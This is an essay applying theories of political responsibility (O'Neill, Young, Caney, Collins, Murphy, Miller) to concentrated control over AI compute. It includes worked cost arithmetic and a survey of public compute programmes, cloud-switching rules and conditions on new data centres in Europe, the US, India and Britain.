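*Agents of Justice* (O'Neill 2001) distinguishes primary agents of justice from secondary ones. Primary agents can decide how to turn principles of justice into institutions, while secondary agents contribute by complying (Williams 2018, *Ranking Agents of Justice*). States are usually the primary agents, and companies, universities and citizens the secondary ones. In a just and capable state, a university could do its part by obeying the law.

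This division works poorly when states are unjust or weak, and both problems arise with compute. The US government has the power to require fair access but has mostly used its power to restrict exports. Many poorer states couldn't enforce a right of access even if they passed one. In such cases, O'Neill looks to what other agents can contribute. She doesn't assign them the state's whole task, because obligations have to be feasible for whoever bears them, as she argues in *Global justice* (2004). A university can't create a national right of access, but it can offer outside researchers fair terms on its own machines, even if no law requires it.

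When many agents could help, each may wait for someone else. Williams imagines a group outside a burning building. A trained firefighter should go in first, because that is their role. If there isn't one, whoever is best able to carry people out should go. If someone in the group started the fire, it seems that person should go first, but a person who uses a wheelchair may be unable to carry out the rescue. Williams concludes that role, capacity and participation in the harm all matter, and that when the agents who should act first fail to do so, the next in line should act.

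Governments have the official role of reducing concentrated control over compute, while hyperscalers have the capacity to reduce it and helped create it. Universities, small firms and citizens are also responsible, but they come much later in the order. In *Agents of Justice*, a book chapter with the same title as O'Neill's article, Dryzek and Tanasoca (2021) object that her account overlooks the obstacles agents meet when they apply principles of justice. For example, a university that wants to give outsiders fair access still has to decide whether a cancer project or a climate model gets the next free week of computing time.

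### Responsibility through taking part

People who only rent chips or use a chatbot may wonder why they owe anything. Young answers a similar question about sweatshops in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). Factory owners say that competitors would undercut them if they raised wages. Retailers don't own the factories, and one American chain had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular shopper. Yet the workers suffer what Young calls structural injustice, in which many people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules together expose large groups to domination or deprivation.

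What Young calls the liability model assigns responsibility to someone who caused a harm and is at fault, as courts usually do. She adds a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns future action and doesn't imply blame. People can meet it only by acting with others, since one shopper's refusal to buy won't change conditions in a factory.

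The market for compute partly fits this description. Lenders prefer customers with long leases, memory makers fill prepaid orders, and universities rent from the cheapest provider. Each choice is lawful and fairly sensible, but together they help the largest buyers stay ahead. Responsibility is much easier to trace here than in the clothing industry, though, because a few boards and ministries make the largest decisions. Young would still blame them when they act wrongly, even though others share responsibility for the outcome.

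In her later book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young offers four guides to what each participant should do. Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describe them as follows, with examples from compute added here:

- **Power** over the process. A city that buys cloud services for all its schools can ask for better terms than a household can.
- **Privilege**, meaning how much someone gains from the injustice. An employee whose shares rise with a developer's lead has more reason to help than a customer who merely gets by.
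- **Interest** in change. A hospital that could lose its computer systems has a great deal at stake.
- **Collective ability**, or how well someone can work with others. Universities already have associations through which they could bargain.

The guides can conflict, and Young doesn't say how to weigh them. The hospital, for example, may have a strong interest and almost no power. She accepts that victims share responsibility, and says sweatshop workers should help to organise for better conditions, often with outside support. This is more reasonable as a claim about who knows what needs to change than as an assignment of blame, which would be harsh.

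However, participation seems a poor test of who is responsible. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. If a rich country cancels its last contract with an American cloud company, it no longer takes part in the process, but it can still press for fair access in international talks. It would be odd if cancelling the contract ended its responsibility. A pensioner who asks a chatbot for a recipe, by contrast, takes part but can do almost nothing.

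Barry and Ferracioli also object that if responsibility depends only on what someone can do from now on, past neglect never counts against them. A government could spend five years signing exclusive contracts, lose its bargaining power, and then leave the work to governments that had been more careful. That is unfair to the careful governments and gives every government a reason to delay. The best solution is to keep Young's forward-looking responsibility but also count past failures, so that a government that weakened itself owes more than one that was always weak.

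### Getting others to do their part

Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, lists six ways to respond when others don't do their share in preventing climate change. A state that wants fairer access to compute has similar options:

1. It could aim lower, and seek a right of access for hospitals only.
2. It could do more itself, and pay for capacity that others should have provided.
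3. It could accept harm to third parties that would normally rule a project out, such as higher electricity bills near a data centre.
4. It could let those who lose out impose burdens on the actors who default, for example through a special levy.
5. It could give up other values, and build on land that it would rather protect.
6. It could change incentives so that fewer actors default.

The last of these relies on Caney's distinction between what agents can do about climate change themselves and what they can do to enable or induce others to act, which is especially important for weak actors. A university with 1,000 H100s had about 0.006% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so lending every chip to people with none would hardly change the overall distribution. But its lawyers could draft model contracts for other universities, its economists could advise a ministry, and its students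 could ask why it signed a secret agreement with a supplier. Caney gives the example of students pressing their universities to sell investments in fossil fuels.

He also stresses timing, since an old power plant or an expiring treaty offers an opportunity that may not return for decades. For compute, such opportunities come when a contract is due for renewal, a company needs planning permission, or governments are still drafting an agreement. A health service that raises its concerns a month after renewing a five-year lease has probably missed its best chance.

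Caney thinks there is no single right response to other people's failures. Someone with more than a fair share should usually take the lead, and it may be unfair to ask anything of someone who has far less, so he expects more of Germany than of Bangladesh. Responsibility also increases with power, so if two people can influence whether a university sells its fossil-fuel investments, the one with more influence has the greater responsibility to act.

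Caney's account covers both what agents can do themselves and what they can get others to do, so it doesn't support using the distinction between them as an excuse to campaign against concentration while signing whatever contract is cheapest. A university that has kept its own contracts short and public is also more convincing when it asks a government to do the same.

### Forming a group that can act

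A hundred universities might together win terms that none could get alone. Until they organise, though, they can't decide anything together, so it is hard to say that "the universities" have a duty to bargain. *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), by the philosopher Stephanie Collins, sets out the puzzle. Only moral agents can have duties to act, and only groups with enough structure are moral agents. If "ought" implies "can", then until such a group forms, nobody seems to have a duty to do what only the group could do.

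Collins's solution is that each individual has a collectivisation duty to take steps towards forming a group. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act. For example, one university could write to the others and ask who would join. Those that reply could agree on how to make decisions and choose a negotiator. The new group would then have a duty to bargain. No step requires a university to do something only the whole group could do.

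*The Tripartite Model* (2019), from Collins's book *Group Duties*, divides groups into three kinds. Collectives, such as Finland or OpenAI, have a procedure for making decisions and can have duties of their own. Coalitions, such as people in several countries who campaign for public compute, share a goal but have no such procedure. Combinations, such as all the world's cloud customers, have neither. Members of coalitions and combinations can have only individual duties to respond to one another with the shared result in view. When a collective has a duty, its members must use their roles to help fulfill it.

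Other philosophers think unorganised people can have duties together. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson describes strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. One wades out, others follow, and they form a human chain without agreeing on a procedure. He adds that a parliament can take years to decide something, so the ability to decide at once can't distinguish groups that have duties from groups that don't. Igneski (2020) likewise holds that a group has a duty to prevent a harm if it can and its members know, or should know, that it can. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher suggests starting from what people know instead of from the type of group.

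For compute, this disagreement makes little difference to what anyone should do next. Unlike people on a beach, who can see the swimmer and one another, universities often can't see each other's cloud contracts. Someone therefore has to contact the rest before they can act, whether or not they already have a duty as a group. The disagreement matters more for blame. If no university ever contacts the others, Igneski could say that the universities, once they knew what they could achieve, failed as a group. On Collins's view, no group has failed, but each university that could have contacted the others may have failed individually.

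Caney, drawing on Lawford-Smith, suggests that everyone has a duty to signal their willingness to cooperate. Collins reaches a similar view in *Beyond Individualism*. Even a very weak actor can usually do this, since it may only need to state publicly that it will join if enough others do. If nobody answers, the actor need not keep spending money on invitations, but it should leave the offer open.

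### When others don't do their share

Suppose ten states plan a shared pool of 50,000 H100-equivalents for research, with each paying for 5,000. Four then pull out. If *n* states agreed and *d* of them default, those that remain must each provide

50,000 ÷ (*n* − *d*)

to keep the pool at its planned size. With four defaults, that is about 8,300 each, or two-thirds more than they agreed to. With eight defaults, it is 25,000, five times as much.

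Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that other people's failures shouldn't increase what morality demands of someone who is already doing their part. He was writing about the duty to help others, which he sees as a shared project. Each person owes only the sacrifice that the project would require of them if everyone cooperated. Asking for more would unfairly make those who cooperate do the work of those who refuse. On this view, each of the six remaining states still owes only what 5,000 chips would have cost it. But Murphy limits only the size of the sacrifice, so a state should still spend what it owes where it does the most good. If hiring a few lawyers could bring back two of the missing states, it should do that before buying more chips.

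David Miller defends a similar limit as a matter of justice. In *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2009), he divides the costs of climate policy first among states, because they can coordinate large numbers of people, and then among each state's citizens. In *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011), he argues that when some of those who share a responsibility default, the people left without help have a claim of justice against the defaulters. Those who have done their part may have humanitarian reasons to do more, but justice doesn't require it.

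In the standard objection, two children are drowning in a pond and two adults stand nearby. Each adult could save one child, but one walks away. Most people think the other should save both if the risk is small. Murphy replies that much of our horror at someone who stops after saving one child is a reaction to their callousness. This is hard to accept as a full answer, since the second child's life seems to be a reason to go back in, whatever stopping would show about the rescuer's character. Anja Karnein argues in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that the unfairness is between the two adults and so is no reason to abandon the child. It would also be strange if an adult who was alone had to save both children, but had to save only one if a selfish person had been there and walked away.

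The objection succeeds for the pond, but most shortages of compute differ from it in important ways:

- The adult can save the second child completely. A state that provides an extra 3,300 H100-equivalents can't replace what a large holder withholds. It would take about 120 such states to match a tenth of Google's compute.
- A drowning child will die within minutes. A research group without chips usually loses time.
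- The adult who walks away doesn't sell swimming services. A state that makes up for a hyperscaler's refusal to share may have to rent the extra chips from that hyperscaler, which then profits from refusing.
- Compute shortages return every year. If some states always fill the gap, others learn that they can leave the pool without consequences.

The two adults also know that a fair share is one child each, but nobody has agreed on fair shares of compute, so it is often unclear whether a state has done its part.

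Some cases are much closer to a rescue. If a supplier suddenly cuts off compute to a neighbouring country's hospitals, a state with spare capacity should lend it at once, even if it has already done more than its share. For ordinary research, Murphy and Miller are closer to right, and states should put most of their extra effort into making the defaulters do their share. The remaining states should still do somewhat more where they easily can and the need is serious, because the researchers who lose out did nothing to cause the default.

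### Contributions that make no visible difference

A university might accept all this and still object that its own contribution makes no difference, because a campaign will succeed or fail whether or not the university joins.

Imagine that 150 universities want a cloud company to promise a year's notice before it ends a contract. The company will agree if at least 100 of them insist, and the promise is worth $200,000 to each university, or $30 million in total. All these numbers are invented. One university's decision matters only if exactly 99 of the other 149 insist. If each of the others does so independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

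C(149, 99) × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

where C(149, 99) is the number of ways to choose 99 universities from 149. If *p* is two-thirds, the chance is about 7%, so joining has an expected value of about $2 million. If *p* is one-half, the chance is about 1 in 53,000, and the expected value is less than $600.

Whether a contribution matters depends heavily on what others are likely to do. When few others are ready, a university does more good by organising them than by making the demand itself, which supports Collins's view that forming a group comes first. When *p* is 90%, the chance of being decisive is practically zero again, this time because the demand will succeed anyway. The university should still join for reasons of fairness, since it would otherwise enjoy the new terms without sharing the work of winning them.

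People can be liable for a harm even if it would have happened without them. Barry and Ferracioli describe two people who each light a fire large enough to burn down a house. The fires merge and the house burns. Both people are liable, although either fire would have been enough. Similarly, a company can't excuse an unfair contract by showing that a rival would have imposed the same terms. But the example works because lighting the fires was wrong. Renting chips at the market price isn't wrong in itself, so a customer's small contribution to the largest suppliers' growth is much harder to condemn.

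### Buying from large holders and working for them

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the firebombing of Dresden, in which each bomber crew added very little to the destruction. Kutz holds that crew members are still accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

On this account, an employee is usually closer to complicity than a customer. Someone who negotiates a developer's exclusive compute leases intends the company to get the capacity and may know that others will go without, while a biologist who rents the same company's model intends only to study proteins. Customers come closer to complicity when they agree to terms that keep others out or lend their reputation to a supplier's campaign against public oversight. Even an employee is complicit only if the joint project is wrong, and most work at a frontier developer has purposes other than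 concentrating control over compute.

Leaving may not be the best response to complicity. An employee who resigns may soon be replaced by someone who cares less about access, and a customer who leaves one hyperscaler often has to choose another. Both avoid taking part but may lose their influence. The burden of acting also matters. Williams holds that agents aren't to blame for declining to act if acting would burden them unfairly or create a new harm. A senior researcher with savings can risk an argument with her employer more easily than a junior colleague whose visa depends on the job.

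### A state, a university and an employee

We can compare the views using three invented cases involving a state, a university and an employee. The state is one of the six that stayed in the research pool. It also buys cloud services for its hospitals, and a hyperscaler wants to build a data centre within its borders. A hyperscaler has offered the university free use of 1,000 H100-equivalents for three years, but could withdraw them at a month's notice. The employee negotiates compute contracts for a frontier developer.

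| View | State | University | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and secondary agents | Write fair-access rules at home; help abroad where others fail | Offer fair access to outsiders even if no law requires it | Obey just laws; help fill gaps they leave |
| Social connection | Use its market to press for change | Act through university associations | Use inside knowledge and work with colleagues |
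| Doing one's part and inducing others | Fund the pool; attach conditions to permits | Avoid lock-in; publish the terms | Propose fairer contracts; persuade managers |
| Collectivisation | Form a buyers' group with other states | Invite others to bargain jointly | Organise colleagues; use her role to help the company do its duty |
| Fair-share limit | Pay for 5,000 H100-equivalents | Give up no more than other universities should | Accept no extra cost because directors default |
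| Taking up the slack | Provide up to 8,300 if the need is serious and the cost bearable | Share some capacity with poorer universities | Accept more cost when the stakes are high |

On all of the views, limited power does not excuse the state from using its own contracts and permits. Before it approves the data centre, it should ask for guaranteed capacity for its hospitals and invite neighbouring states to ask for the same. The views differ on whether it should make up the four missing contributions to the pool. Since the pool is for research, the state should probably keep its own contribution to about 5,000 H100-equivalents, try to persuade the states that left to return, and reserve some capacity for emergencies. If it is poorer than those states, Caney's account gives it a further reason not to replace their contributions.

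No view plainly requires the university to refuse the offer. If it refused, the hyperscaler would keep the chips and researchers would lose 3,000 chip-years of computing. But the university should ask for longer notice, keep its software portable, and tell other universities what terms it got. If the company won't give longer notice, Murphy's limit suggests that the university may still accept, because it shouldn't have to bear such a large loss alone. Young and Collins give it more reason to hold out if others will join. It should refuse if the contract forbids it to discuss the terms or bargain jointly with other universities, because it would give up its best means of changing the company's behaviour.

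An employee can't make her company share compute, but she can propose shorter leases, write a right to sublet unused capacity into a draft contract, and show managers what each would cost. A group of specialists that the company can't easily replace could ask for more. Murphy and Miller would say she doesn't have to ruin her career to make up for directors who won't do their part, and this seems right for ordinary questions of access.

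Her situation is different if she discovers that colleagues are building a secret loyalty into a model that an army will use. Only a few people may know, so her report could be the one that stops it, and she can no longer say that nothing she does would make a difference. Because the possible harm is also enormous, she should refuse to help and should report it to someone able to intervene, even if she would suffer seriously for it.

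## What smaller actors have done and what it achieved

Governments, regulators and universities that can't change the distribution of compute on their own have mostly tried four things: building public machines, buying computing time together, making it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, and attaching conditions to new data centres.

These efforts often mix three aims: changing the overall distribution of compute, giving people who depend on a large supplier an alternative, and building skills and institutions that would let a country do more later. A programme can serve one of these aims quite well even if it has no hope of achieving another.

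### What a billion dollars buys

The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about as much computing power as 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and its power equipment. At this price,

$1 billion ÷ $50,000 = 20,000 H100-equivalents

OpenAI was using about 1,743,000 at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, so a billion dollars would buy just over 1% of that.

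Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's largest public AI machine, cost £225 million (about $300 million), excluding electricity and staff. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that should buy 6,000. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia chips with the same rated speed as the H100, which suggests that the price is about right. Its capacity is 0.3% of OpenAI's total.

The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold between 2025 and 2030. If the world's compute keeps tripling every year, it will grow 243-fold over the same period, and Britain's public share of it will fall to about a twelfth of what it was. The share would fall even if the world's compute only doubled each year, because it would still grow 32-fold.

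Programmes of this size can't change the overall distribution of compute, but they may still be worth having. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls for a large research commons that would give scientists access to frontier-scale compute. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that it would not match the budgets of the biggest laboratories, but thinks that having less might push researchers towards methods the laboratories overlook. This may sometimes happen, though the experiments needed to find better methods also require compute.

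### Europe's public machines

Europe has the largest pooled system. In 2018 the EU created the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and nearly forty states buy supercomputers together. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 30,324 AI chips in operation in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way. If each of them matched an H100, they would equal 3.3% of OpenAI's total. The real figure is lower because many of the chips are older models with at most a third of an H100's rated speed. The machines' purchase budgets total €1.23 billion, and the EU contributes 47%.

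Between December 2021 and January 2026, EuroHPC awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. A node is a single server, often with several chips. The average project received about 62,000 node-hours, enough to keep seven servers busy for a year. A research group can do a lot with that, but it can't train a frontier model.

EuroHPC's nineteen "AI factories" combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and technical support. Thirteen "antennas" provide support in places without a machine and connect users to one elsewhere. The factories and antennas have mobilised €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), but the hardware has been slow to arrive. In January 2026, six of the factories were giving users access to older machines while they waited for new ones, and ten had no machine yet. The other three were relying on large systems that weren't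 yet in full production.

One of those three, JUPITER in Germany, was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That rank overstates its standing, because the ranking covers only machines whose owners submit results, and most companies don't submit their AI clusters. JUPITER has 24,000 H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle has about 29 times as many. Another of the three, France's Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027.

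Users apply through different routes, depending on what they need:

| Route | Intended for | How EuroHPC chooses | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and beginners | First come, first served | Two working days |
| Benchmark and development | Testing and writing code | Monthly cut-off | Two weeks after the cut-off |
| AI and data-intensive | Scientific AI projects | First come, first served, after peer review; cut-off every two months | One month |
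| Regular | Projects that need a large share of a machine | Peer review; two cut-offs a year | Four months |
| Extreme scale | The very largest projects | Peer review; two cut-offs a year | Six months |

EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* promises two-day service, which is faster than many private suppliers could manage in a shortage. But a group that narrowly misses a cut-off for regular access could wait six months for the next one and then four more months for a decision. In that time the best open models would have improved considerably.

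Demand from small firms is strong. FFplus, a European programme that helps them use supercomputers for generative AI, capped its second call at 250 proposals and reached the cap in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre. Closing a call when it reaches a cap favours firms that already have applications ready, which aren't necessarily those with the most to gain.

Location also affects who benefits. The think tank interface found that the factories mostly offer general-purpose infrastructure, and that only the one in Stuttgart exclusively targets industries in which its region is strong. It expects sites near large pools of AI talent to attract more users. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, ask whether the sites could become "cathedrals in the desert", impressive buildings with little around them. Remote access should help keep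 the computers in use, but it should do less to bring the local companies and jobs that governments hope will follow.

EuroHPC gives researchers and small firms an alternative to renting from a hyperscaler if they can wait and their work has an end date. It is much less useful to a hospital that wants to move its daily services off a commercial cloud, because most large allocations last twelve months.

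### The planned gigafactories

The EU's next step is much bigger. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite consortia to build four "AI gigafactories" with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. The sites would open with 220,000 between them and expand only if the next EU budget funds the expansion.

The company-led consortia would own and run the sites, and public bodies would buy computing time on them for five years. The EU may pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match that payment. Each site would cost at least €4–5 billion, so private investors would provide most of the money.

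Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only about €1 billion of the EU's contribution is firm. With matching money from the states, that makes €2 billion, or $2.3 billion at $1.15 to the euro. The calculation used for Isambard-AI then gives

$2.3 billion ÷ $50,000 = 46,000 H100-equivalents

or 2.6% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, and about a fifth of the 220,000 with which the gigafactories would open.

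Even counting all 220,000, the gigafactories would barely change how compute is distributed worldwide. EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they would have 18 months to start operating (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). If the world's 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 keep tripling each year, there will be about 250 million by the middle of 2028. The gigafactories would then have less than 0.1% of the total, or about 0.24% if growth slowed to a doubling each year.

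The programme could do more for users who need an alternative supplier. Half the public computing time at medium-sized sites, and 40% at large ones, will initially go to ready-to-use AI services, such as models that a public office can use without its own engineers. This may be the most valuable part of the plan, because the argument from domination applies most strongly to public services that can't easily switch suppliers. But the amounts are small. By the same arithmetic, the public money for a medium-sized site would pay for about 4,600 H100-equivalents, half of them for these services.

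A public laboratory that wanted to train a very large model would be in a weaker position. The operator has to give it enough of the machine in one block only on a "best-efforts" basis. If commercial customers have already booked the machine, the laboratory may have to wait.

Those customers could include the companies Europe hopes to depend on less. The tender lets hyperscalers become "anchor customers", large buyers that commit to using a site, and exempts the services they run there from many of the rules on European control and data storage, though not from the screening of end users. A hyperscaler could therefore rent much of a gigafactory and resell the capacity to European companies under its own brand. The tender allows this because big customers make it easier to borrow billions of euros. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes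 the public role as guaranteed demand for sites that industry runs.

Some of the conditions on the gigafactories protect the public. A European-controlled organisation must lead each project, and a public body must approve any substantial change of ownership. The price per unit of computing can't rise when a site expands. Within four years of opening, each site should have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software. If consortia meet these terms, Europe will have the software, as well as engineers and public officials who know how to buy and run very large systems. This makes the gigafactories more promising as preparation than as a way to change who holds compute today.

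### Buying together

The gigafactories are also a test of whether states can pool their money without some leaving the rest to pay. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, eighteen EU countries have signed the joint purchasing agreement. Two states can share the cost of a site, for example by paying €120 million and €80 million towards a required €200 million. A state that commits money but gets no site can still buy computing time at another site.

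EuroHPC JU limits the damage from defaults by making each state responsible only for the site on its own territory. A state owes nothing if no consortium wins there, and if it defaults on its own site, the other sites can still go ahead.

The arrangement still depends on every national budget arriving in time. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that states could finish their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites was 3 December 2026. Bringing in more countries is worth a delay of a few months.

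States that commit no money can't take part in the joint purchase. This is reasonable among fairly rich countries, but a similar rule elsewhere would exclude the countries that most need help. In 2024 T20 Brasil, a network of research institutes that advises the G20, noted that in poorer countries public spending on compute competes directly with spending on health care and education. It recommended shared regional infrastructure because not every country can afford a large investment of its own. By joining a regional pool, a country could buy access for its hospitals and universities without paying for a whole data centre.

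### Programmes in America, India and Britain

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation runs it with other federal agencies, and researchers and teachers apply for time on government supercomputers or credits for commercial services. Nvidia promised the pilot $30 million in support, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits. An official task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. That would buy at most 52,000 H100-equivalents at $50,000 each, or 3% of OpenAI's total. In August 2026, Goodman still described the federal effort as nascent.

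The pilot has given hundreds of projects resources they would otherwise have lacked. But the donated credits come from the largest suppliers, so they don't give anyone an alternative to those suppliers. A company that donates credits this year can stop next year, and by then researchers may have built their work around its software.

New York chose to buy its own machines through Empire AI, a consortium of universities with shared computing in Buffalo. The state announced it in 2024 with more than $400 million of public and private money. $400 million spent entirely on compute could buy about 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of OpenAI's total. The consortium's first machine had only about a hundred H100s. Researchers at member universities don't depend on a cloud company's goodwill for this computing, but universities outside the consortium gain little.

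California's CalCompute is still a plan, so it does not yet give anyone an alternative supplier of compute. SB 53 set up a consortium to design the public computing cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but even this work is conditional on funding. A good design could still help California act quickly when money becomes available.

India subsidises users instead of buying the chips. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, eligible start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent chips from vetted private companies, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. Some of these chips don't match an H100, but even if they all did, they would equal only 2.2% of OpenAI's total.

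The Indian scheme started quickly because the government didn't have to build data centres. It also brings business to Indian cloud companies, which spreads ownership a little. One start-up, Sarvam AI, received time on 4,096 H100s and released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in early 2026. India now has people who have trained fairly large models, and they will keep that experience even if the subsidy ends. But users would then immediately have to pay more for compute, so their access is less secure than it would be with public machines that the government had already paid for.

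In Britain, researchers and smaller companies can apply for free time on Isambard-AI and on a smaller system in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so it could give 54 groups 100 chips each. A hundred chips is enough for useful work on medicine or AI safety that a company might have no reason to fund.

### Paying the companies one depends on

Most of these programmes buy from the same companies whose power worries the programmes' supporters. The chips for Europe's gigafactories will still come from America, according to Stan (2026), *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware. T20 Brasil warned that governments could spend scarce public money on "rewarding this concentration".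 It wanted them instead to support open standards and policies that make it easier to buy chips and software separately.

The financial part of this criticism involves small sums. If all €2 billion of firm public funding for the gigafactories went to Nvidia, it would equal about 2% of the company's data-centre sales in a single quarter of 2026. And while chips are sold out, Nvidia would sell them to someone else anyway, so a public purchase adds little to its revenue. The main effect is that a university gets chips that would otherwise have gone to another company.

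The defence works less well for cloud rental, because the hyperscaler keeps the chips and can raise the price when the contract ends. When a government buys a machine, the supplier can't take it back, and the public body decides who uses it. Buying therefore protects much better against domination than renting, even if both enrich an American company.

Dependence on a supplier's software is harder to avoid. Researchers who write everything for Nvidia's chips may find it expensive to switch to another manufacturer's. EuroHPC has reduced this risk by using AMD chips in LUMI, its supercomputer in Finland. Requiring open software may reduce this dependence more than refusing to buy from large suppliers, which would mostly leave public researchers without chips.

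Europe could also create new dominant suppliers by trying to escape the old ones. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, observes that national technology programmes have often served a few favoured domestic companies. If Europe replaced Amazon with a single European cloud company, a hospital would be no freer to switch providers.

### Who decides inside a public facility

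Public ownership moves decisions about compute from a company to an agency, but it doesn't necessarily give users any say. Garrido-Merchán (2026) examines this in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, using the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tend to have, one of which is that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.

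By this standard, the National AI Research Resource is only partly a commons. Garrido-Merchán finds it strong on monitoring, but administrators decide who is eligible and how much compute each project gets. EuroHPC's users don't govern it either, but it does better on another of Ostrom's features, because national centres operate within a wider European body. For example, the Czech centre IT4Innovations says in *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* that it reserves 35% of its Karolina machine for projects that EuroHPC selects.

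Garrido-Merchán classifies institutions from published evidence, which doesn't show whether users would get better results with more power. There are reasons to doubt that users should have complete control. Farmers who share an irrigation channel depend on it for decades and help maintain it, whereas many supercomputer users apply once, pay nothing and leave. Existing users might also write rules that favour themselves over newcomers.

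A moderate reform would give some seats on the committees that set the rules to users and to people whose applications failed. Agencies could also publish how they score proposals and allow appeals. These details matter because, as Lovén points out, public compute moves gatekeeping into the allocation rules rather than removing it. A university isn't obviously freer when a public committee cuts off its access without explanation than when Amazon does.

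Garrido-Merchán argues that people who pool compute to train a model share the effort but not the power if someone then restricts access to its weights. An agency could avoid this by requiring open weights for models trained with large public grants, except where release would be dangerous.

### The right to leave a cloud company

Regulators can also help cloud customers without buying any chips. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove many of the contractual and technical obstacles to switching. Companies cannot require more than two months' notice, and the switch should normally take no more than 30 days. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for it.

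Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital stores 2,000 terabytes with one company and would have to pay $50 a terabyte to move them. Leaving would cost it $100,000, plus the cost of adapting its software. Without the fee, the hospital could more credibly threaten to leave, which may get it better terms even if it stays.

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main law on the power of large technology platforms. Gatekeepers can be required to treat others fairly and to let services work together. The Commission planned to finish within about a year.

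Britain's Competition and Markets Authority completed a long study of the cloud market in July 2025. The study found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. The authority's inquiry group recommended that it consider using new powers to set rules for the two companies.

Some customers stay with a provider because they are satisfied, so a low switching rate doesn't prove that customers feel trapped. But fees and incompatible software make leaving harder, and rules against them help people who depend on one company. These rules don't change who owns the chips, and during a shortage a hospital with the right to leave may find no other provider with capacity.

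Goodman addresses this gap by suggesting that telecommunications rules apply to cloud companies where they control a bottleneck. A "common carrier", such as a telephone company, has to serve everyone on reasonable terms and can't favour some customers over others. Under a similar rule, a cloud company couldn't turn away a university for competing with the company's own laboratory.

Equal treatment is hard to define when there isn't enough compute for everyone. A developer that promises to spend $250 billion is a different kind of customer from a university that wants 1,000 chips for a year. A regulator could allow discounts that reflect real savings and require each company to reserve part of its capacity for smaller buyers. Without some reserve, a company could offer everyone the same price and still have nothing left to sell to the university.

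### Conditions on new data centres

A local authority without chips may still control land, planning permission or electricity that a data-centre builder needs. Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, describes a planned German site that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ about 120 people. Kapoor concludes that the old bargain of public infrastructure in return for mass employment no longer works. He wants developers to help pay for the grid, add renewable power and open publicly funded computing to researchers and smaller firms.

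Most conditions so far have concerned electricity. Under a 2025 decision in Ohio, large new data centres that buy from the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. The capacity developers requested then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, though many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative. Also in 2025, Ireland's regulator decided that new data centres must have generation or storage to match their demand, and must eventually cover 80% of their yearly use with additional Irish renewable power.

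These rules protect other electricity customers. They may also slightly increase concentration, because a hyperscaler can promise twelve years of payments much more easily than a start-up can.

Goodman also suggests asking for computing time. Her "civic compute credits" would require hyperscalers to set aside part of a new data centre for non-profit groups, local governments and schools or universities, which would decide how to use it. She compares this to a public park, and to the channels that American cable companies had to reserve for public, educational and government use when they built their networks.

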